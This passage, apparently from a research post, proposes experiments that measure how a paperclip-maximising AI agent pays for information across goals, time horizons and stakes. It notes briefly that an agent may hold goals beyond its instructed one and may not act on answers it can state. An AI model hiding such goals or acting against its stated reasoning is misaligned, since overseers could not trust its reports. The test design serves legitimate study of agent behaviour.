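| As many paperclips as possible, B yields 101 or 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row changes only the goal. Method A is certain to satisfy the new goal, so the agent has no reason to pay for information about B. The third row tests whether the agent buys information that could not change its choice. An agent that also pays in this row may like information, or may have learned in training that asking for more is usually a good idea.

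The two middle columns separate the effect of time from that of scale. An agent that treats all periods equally should pay the same in both. If it pays 100 for ten factories but only 65 for ten periods, it behaves as if it had a discount factor of about 0.9.

A further test could measure how fast an agent's demand for evidence grows with the stakes. The experimenter could sell noisy measurements for one paperclip each, instead of a complete answer, and then make the stakes a thousand times larger. As in the earlier examples, the agent should buy only a few dozen more measurements to choose between two methods, but about 32 times as many to set a furnace temperature. An agent that always spent the same share of the stakes on research would buy a thousand times as many in both cases.

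The experimenter would need to observe what the agent buys instead of asking what it would buy, because a model that can give the right answer may still not act on it. The task should also have an unfamiliar story, so that the model can't repeat a textbook solution. The hardest part is controlling the agent's goal, because telling it to make as many paperclips as possible doesn't guarantee that it has no other goals. Repeating the experiment with differently trained copies of the same model would help.

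The results would still cover only short horizons, unless the agent believed that its choice would really affect a distant future. But they could reveal differences that existing evidence doesn't settle. For example, an agent might pay ten times as much for research when it has ten factories, but hardly more when it has ten periods. Such an agent would do more research if it controlled more factories, but not if it had a longer future.
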